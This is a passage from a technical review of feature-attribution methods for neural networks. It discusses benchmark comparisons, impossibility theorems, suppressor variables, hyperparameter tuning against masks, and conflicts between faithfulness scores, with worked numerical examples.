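|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 | 8 of 11 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 | 9 of 11 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 | 1 of 11 |

Network size made little difference. The 90 comparisons within families of networks covered five attribution methods and two scores. The largest network was significantly best in 11, smaller ones did as well or better in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining didn't help consistently either, with 15 significant results in favour of it and 15 against.

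The table also shows that target size can determine which method scores higher. The average pneumothorax outline covers 709 pixels, but one cell of a 7×7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024, so Grad-CAM can't trace such a region even if it picks the right cell. On the larger targets, it usually beat Integrated Gradients on the convolutional networks but lost on both vision transformers, where its adaptation raises the problems described earlier. The best Integrated Gradients score for pneumothorax is more than twice the chance level, although Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero. Its best score for cats and dogs is only about 1.2 times chance.

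The study's other score, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so it can't score above 0.5, which is the chance level for methods with both signs. The score therefore can't be used to compare the two kinds of method. The study's baseline of zero for Grad-CAM is also too low. The outlines of the cats and dogs cover about 30% of the image, so a uniform positive map would score about 0.15. The two transformers' Grad-CAM maps scored 0.155 and 0.158.

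Some of the low results for Integrated Gradients could come from its settings. On the COVID-19 X-rays, it scored lower than the vanilla gradient on all 11 networks. But the vanilla gradient maps showed magnitudes, and if Integrated Gradients kept its signs, its ranking put strongly negative pixels last. The baseline may also have lowered its scores. The networks received pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, so a baseline of zero, a common default in software, would be mid-grey instead of black. Testing both baselines and both ways of handling signs would take little compute compared with training the networks.

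Larger networks don't reliably produce maps that match human outlines. This doesn't mean their maps are less faithful, since a faithful map can fall outside a human outline.

### When the methods disagree

Siegel and colleagues found that mapping methods can disagree in a way that could mislead a medical study. They trained a network to predict people's age from brain scans and compared its maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis with those for similar healthy people. The ventricles (fluid-filled spaces that the disease can enlarge) mattered more in patients in the maps from Grad-CAM, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Guided Backpropagation, but less in those from SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input. A second network with different starting weights gave a similar split.

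The researchers write that the two accounts can't both be true, but that doesn't follow from the maps alone, because the methods measure different things. On the saturating curve 1 − e^(−5x), raising x from 0.2 to 1 increases its contribution from 0.63 to 0.99, while the slope falls from 1.84 to 0.03. Enlarged ventricles could likewise add more years to the predicted age and still have a smaller gradient. The researchers also divided each map by its own 99th percentile, so a region could appear to matter less only because other regions had gained more.

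DeepLIFT's result is evidence against saturation as the full explanation. DeepLIFT measures contributions relative to a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, so it would show an increase on the saturating curve, but here its result matched SmoothGrad's. Simulating larger ventricles in the scans and recording the predicted age would test the claim more directly than adding another attribution method.

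Disagreement between valid methods is to be expected. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, can be written as simple approximations of the network that differ in the region they cover and in how they measure error. They prove that no method can be best for every region. A majority vote among methods is therefore a poor way to choose between two maps that differ, since most of the methods may use a region or error measure that doesn't suit the question.

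### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. One of these questions is whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score.

Two one-feature models show why. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires both attributions to be 1. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. A rule based only on the attribution can't tell the two models apart. Using more steps doesn't help, because the exact attributions are identical.

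The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such pairs, as the class of neural networks easily is. It concerns the worst case. Trained networks may behave more regularly, in which case a large attribution could often accompany a positive slope. Finding out how often it does requires experiments on the kind of network in use.

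Integrated Gradients is still right about the quantity it computes, because the feature accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in both models. The theorem doesn't cover the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad, which don't satisfy completeness. Both methods distinguish f from g. SmoothGrad does so at any noise level, because g is a quadratic and its average slope around x = 1 is still −1. But the saturating curve shows that neither method measures how much the score would fall if the feature went back to zero.

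Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs. In the example, one extra evaluation at x = 1.01 is enough, since f gives 1.01 and g gives about 0.99. An image has too many combinations of pixels to test them all this way, but an attribution map can suggest a few regions to change.

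## Tuning the methods on a validation set before comparing them

Several of the tests described so far ran attribution methods at default settings, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. One remedy is to tune the settings on a validation set before comparing the methods on a test set. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) did this to compare its own method, PatternLocal, fairly with ten others. PatternLocal is designed to keep attribution away from features called suppressor variables.

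### Suppressor variables

A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical link to the target on its own but still helps a model predict it. Suppose a model must recover a signal s from two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise unrelated to s. The perfect model is x₁ − x₂. By itself, x₂ contains no information about s, but subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives a visual example, in which a network uses background pixels to correct for the lighting when detecting an object.

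If s = 3 and d = 2, the input is (5, 2), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of 5 and −2. The −2 accurately describes the model, because setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 3 to 5. Gjølbye and colleagues count it as a false positive, because x₂ contains no information about s.

Both views are reasonable for different purposes. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions to suppressors mislead a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, or a person who wants to know what to change to get a different outcome. But a developer who wants to know how a network will react to a different background needs those attributions. The paper adds that using a watermark as a suppressor isn't shortcut learning, and that the model won't necessarily do worse on images without the watermark.

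PatternLocal first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, as LIME does. It then applies this model to the training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input. Each feature's attribution is proportional to its covariance with the linear model's output across these weighted examples. In the example, the output is s, which varies with x₁ but not x₂, so the suppressor x₂ gets zero attribution.

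Because the covariances come from the training data, PatternLocal can also give a high value to a feature that the network ignores. If a third measurement were an exact copy of s and the model never used it, PatternLocal would give it the same value as x₁. This violates the dummy axiom, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

How much of the suppressor disappears depends on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from the input. For a related three-feature example, the paper derives a value of exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance, but the derivation uses the covariances of the unweighted data, and weighting changes them. In the two-feature example, if s and d are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the weights follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation h, the value of x₂ is −1/(1 + h²) times that of x₁. This ratio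 is −0.1 for h = 3 and −0.5 for h = 1, and it approaches −1, the ratio in the model itself, as h shrinks. The bandwidth therefore affects whether the map describes the data or the network. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned it along with other settings.

### The images and the search

The main test used XAI-TRIS, a collection of 64×64 images of Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. The pixels that belong to the shapes form the mask, the set of pixels that count as relevant. The benchmark has three tasks:

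- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. The mask covers both places, because a missing shape is as informative as a present one.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either positive or negative, and the class depends on whether their signs match.
- In the rigid task, the shapes appear at random positions and in random orientations.

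The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. Smoothing turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise on top of the shape.

The XOR task shows why suppressors are hard to define. Neither shape's sign alone gives any information about the class, so a test of single features would classify both shapes as irrelevant. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that published definitions of suppressors partly contradict one another, and that features can be informative only in combination.

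Each version of the benchmark has 40,000 images, split into 36,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. The main results are for a fully connected network, which has no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. The comparison included neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad.

For each method with adjustable settings, a search program tried 200 combinations, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It minimised the earth mover's distance between the map and the mask. This is the least work needed to move the absolute attributions, like a pile of sand, until they cover the mask evenly, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Dividing by the greatest distance between two pixels gives a score from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

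| Method | Settings searched |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10–200 steps; trapezoid rule or Gauss-Legendre |
| GradientShap | 5–50 samples; noise level from 0 to 0.30 |
| LIME | Bandwidth from 0.5 to 30 |
| PatternLocal | LIME's bandwidth; its own bandwidth; strength of a penalty on large values; shape of the weighting curve |
| Vanilla gradient, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation, two edge filters | None |

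GradientShap is a form of Expected Gradients that also adds noise to the input. The researchers ran a separate search for each dataset, task, signal strength and network, and each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. Neither the paper nor its supplement lists the selected values, so readers can't tell how many steps or samples were used for any of the results.

### What the synthetic images reward

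PatternLocal clearly did best on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where the two edge filters did as well or better. Edge filters mark abrupt changes in brightness without using the network, so their maps can't explain its decisions. Their success means that a method can score well here just by finding the shape.

A further experiment on XOR images gives better evidence that PatternLocal does what it was designed to do. When the researchers replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, every other method scored worse, while PatternLocal's scores stayed about the same.

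The earth mover's distance can also penalise a faithful map. In the linear task, a network could decide by checking only for the T. A faithful map would then put all its attribution on the T's position, but half of it would have to move to the L's position to match the mask. If the two are 40 pixels apart, the score is about 0.5 × 40/89 = 0.22. The search minimised this distance, although Gjølbye and colleagues recognise that a network may use only some of the relevant pixels. They therefore also report the share of attribution outside the mask, which would be zero here.

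### How tuning can select a less accurate integral

The step count of Integrated Gradients affects only how accurately the method approximates its integral, so choosing the count by comparing attributions with a mask can select the wrong value. The following example is a made-up illustration of this problem, not a finding of the paper.

Let F = x₁ + f(x₂), where f is the earlier ReLU example, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The input is (2, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), and only x₁ is inside the mask. The exact attributions are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so a third of the total attribution is outside the mask. With only two pixels, this share is also the earth mover's distance.

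| Calculation | Attribution of x₂ | Share outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 33.3% |
| Right-hand sum, 10 steps | 0.80 | 28.6% |
| Right-hand sum, 200 steps | 0.99 | 33.1% |
| Trapezoid rule, 10 steps | 0.90 | 31.0% |
| Trapezoid rule, 200 steps | 0.995 | 33.2% |

A search that minimises the last column would choose 10 steps over 200 with either rule, although the error in x₂ is 20 times larger with 10 steps. Of the two rules, only the trapezoid rule was an option in the 2025 benchmark. If the mask contained x₂ instead of x₁, the same search would choose 200 steps, so the choice depends on which pixels the mask contains. Checking the completeness gap and doubling the step count both test accuracy without a mask.

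The effect may have been tiny in the benchmark, because the search averaged over many images and errors in different pixels partly cancel. If so, there was little reason to tune the step count. Once the integral has converged, adding steps or switching between the two rules barely changes the map. Any difference the search finds between these settings is numerical error, and the search selects the setting whose error moves the maps closest to the masks.

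Random error affects the loss differently, because the loss uses absolute values. If the exact attribution of a background pixel is 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the estimate's average absolute value is 0.16. Sampling noise makes the background look more important, so more samples will usually lower the loss. GradientShap's search should therefore tend towards its upper limit of 50 samples. That limit may have been too low, since Achara and colleagues used at least 512 draws for Expected Gradients on language models.

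### Brain scans with artificial lesions

The second dataset contained 7,500 brain-scan slices, split equally between training, validation and testing. Each slice had three to five artificial lesions, and a convolutional network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, while the other methods scored individual pixels. The table gives the average earth mover's distance (EMD) and the share of attribution outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. It gives each measure first for the whole map, then for only the parts with at least about 90% of the maximum importance.

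| Method | EMD, whole map | Outside, whole map | EMD, top parts | Outside, top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 89.8% | 0.158 | 55.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 89.7% | 0.171 | 56.9% |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.167 | 80.3% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |
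| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 95.0% | 0.276 | 100.0% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |

On whole maps, Integrated Gradients did best and PatternLocal came second to last, behind even the untuned vanilla gradient. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on both benchmarks, but on these scans it leads in only one of the four columns. They argue that the top parts of the maps give a more realistic comparison, because superpixel methods spread much of their attribution over moderately important regions that people would ignore.

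That is a fair point about how people read a heatmap, but the cutoff affects the methods differently. PatternLocal kept an average of 2.5 superpixels per scan, which could cover several lesions. A pixel map may keep only a few isolated pixels. If these all lie on one of four equally large lesions, three quarters of the attribution has to be moved to the other three, so the map gets a poor EMD even though every pixel it kept is on a lesion. The share of attribution outside the lesions doesn't have this problem, and on that measure Integrated Gradients stayed well ahead, although its results varied greatly from scan to scan. It would be better to keep the same area of every map or to report several cutoffs.

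Sarpong and Commey recommend that any investigation of disagreement start by checking that the methods explain the same output and use features of the same size. A method that scores superpixels and one that scores pixels fail the second check. Averaging the Integrated Gradients values within each superpixel and scoring the result would show how much of the difference comes from feature size.

### Is it fair to tune?

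The argument for tuning is that defaults can be poor for a particular dataset, and researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the methods they compare it with. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that tuning helps. Its software tries settings from a grid and keeps those with the best ABPC, a faithfulness score that compares the effects of removing the most important features first and removing the least important first. On abdominal scans, tuning put more of the attribution on the liver for most methods, especially LIME and KernelSHAP, whose results depend on how the program divides the image into superpixels.

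The search used a faithfulness score and not the liver masks, so this evidence isn't circular. In the PatternLocal benchmark, by contrast, the search minimised the same loss that served as the main score. The supplement repeats the tuning on smaller images with mean squared error as the loss, but that loss compares the map with the same kind of mask.

The searches were unequal even though each had 200 trials. Five methods had nothing to tune, and the settings searched for Integrated Gradients affected only its accuracy, not its baseline, which determines what it computes. PatternLocal had four settings, including a bandwidth and a penalty that change the explanation itself, so tuning could fit its explanations to the masks in a way that wasn't possible for Integrated Gradients. A fairer search would have included several baselines for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and perhaps a blur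 for every method that scores pixels, since blurring helped so much in the grid tests.

The larger objection is that the masks mark where the image generator put the class information, not what the network used. A network with over 90% accuracy must use some of that information, but it may not use all of it, and it may also use suppressors outside the mask. Tuning on the masks therefore favours settings that make the network appear to use the whole shape and nothing else.

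A benchmark can instead compute its target from the network's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* uses generated data in which a component, such as a bird's wing, can be removed without leaving a hole. The component's true importance is the network's output with it minus the output without it. In the suppressor example, removing x₂ changes the output from 3 to 5, so its importance is −2 and Integrated Gradients is right. This target has a weakness too. If either of two components is enough for the full score, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of zero.

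Most users also have no masks, and those who had a correct mask for every image wouldn't need an attribution map. In the published version of their paper, Gjølbye and colleagues also apply PatternLocal to recordings of brain activity from people imagining movement. They had no exact mask for these recordings, so they could judge the explanations only by their physiological plausibility. Settings tuned on Tetris shapes may not suit such data.

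### What a separate test set corrects

A separate test set corrects for luck in the search. With 200 trials, the setting that did best on the validation images probably did so partly by chance, so it will score slightly worse on new images. For PatternLocal on the brain scans, the EMD had a standard deviation of 0.034 between images, which gives a standard error of about 0.0007 for the average over 2,500 validation images. Even if 200 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look only about 0.002 better than it was. The gap between PatternLocal and Integrated Gradients was 0.065, so luck in the search can't explain it. With 50 validation images, the best setting would look about 0.013 better than it was, which is more than the gap between some methods in the table.

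New images can't correct for a poor target, because their masks come from the same generator and relate to the network in the same way. In the constructed example, 10 steps would beat 200 however many similar images were tested. A test set also doesn't correct for unequal search spaces or show whether a range was too narrow.

The search also minimises an average, and Bansal and colleagues found that an average can hide changes in individual explanations. Two settings with the same validation loss may therefore give quite different maps for the same patient.

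### Searching over methods as well as settings

Some programs choose the method too. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduced AutoXAI, which recommends a method and its settings based on the user's data, model and preferred evaluation measures. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models that match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Five people marked the words that justified each match, producing 512 annotated pairs. The program then scored 11 methods, weighting faithfulness and plausibility (agreement with the human markings) equally.

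| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| GradientShap | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

The table shows the top three methods and the last. Occlusion, which hides a few tokens at a time, won because of its plausibility. Faithfulness varied by only 0.04 across all 11 methods and plausibility by 0.32, so with equal weights, plausibility determined most of the ranking. GradientShap would come first only if faithfulness had more than about 92% of the weight. People mark the words that would convince them, but the model may have used others. A search that rewards plausibility can therefore select a method because that method hides a model's odd behaviour.

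The winner also depended on how the search handled the two scores. When the program combined them into one number, an exhaustive search of 35 combinations selected the vanilla gradient, with a score of 0.784. When it treated them as separate goals, an exhaustive search selected occlusion, whose two scores average 0.80. Because that average is higher, the first search should also have selected occlusion if both searches had used the same scores with equal weights.

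Kriš and colleagues' configuration listed 10 or 15 samples for GradientShap and 80 or 90 for LIME and KernelSHAP. Tuning selected the larger number for all three, along with a noise level of 0.1 for GradientShap. This would happen by chance one time in eight, but we would also expect it if more samples would have helped. Integrated Gradients is in the configuration with 40 or 60 steps, but it does not appear in the results. The paper describes no separate test set, so its scores may be slightly too high.

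### When faithfulness scores disagree

Tuning on a faithfulness score doesn't require masks, but someone still has to choose the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only the selected features remain (a small fall is better). Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the selected features are removed (a large fall is better). Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the size of the change in the model's output when the input changes.

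Suppose a text contains the words A, B and C. The model's score rises by 0.6 if the text contains A, B or both, and by another 0.3 if it contains C. The full text scores 0.9.

| Selected word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

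A scores better on sufficiency, and C scores better on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are exact, so more samples won't resolve the disagreement. Infidelity can differ from both because it depends on the size of the attributions. Doubling every attribution doesn't change the ranking of the words or the other two scores, but it does change the predictions used to calculate infidelity.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to overcome such conflicts by training a network to produce explanations that do well on ten faithfulness scores at once. They prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten, provided a map exists whose summed attributions best match the effect of removing every possible group of features. The example with three words has no such map. Removing A as well as C has the same effect as removing C alone, so A should get zero, and so should B, by the same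 argument. But removing A and B together has a larger effect than removing C, so their attributions should sum to more than C's. In experiments on 12 tasks, DeepFaith had the highest overall faithfulness. But its training used the same ten scores to select examples, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would do on a different measure.

Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They break down each of eight faithfulness scores by which changed inputs it compares, which response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. The intended use should justify each choice.

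They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, which serves as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference profile just above the approval threshold to one of a much stronger applicant, because the notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved.

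How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.
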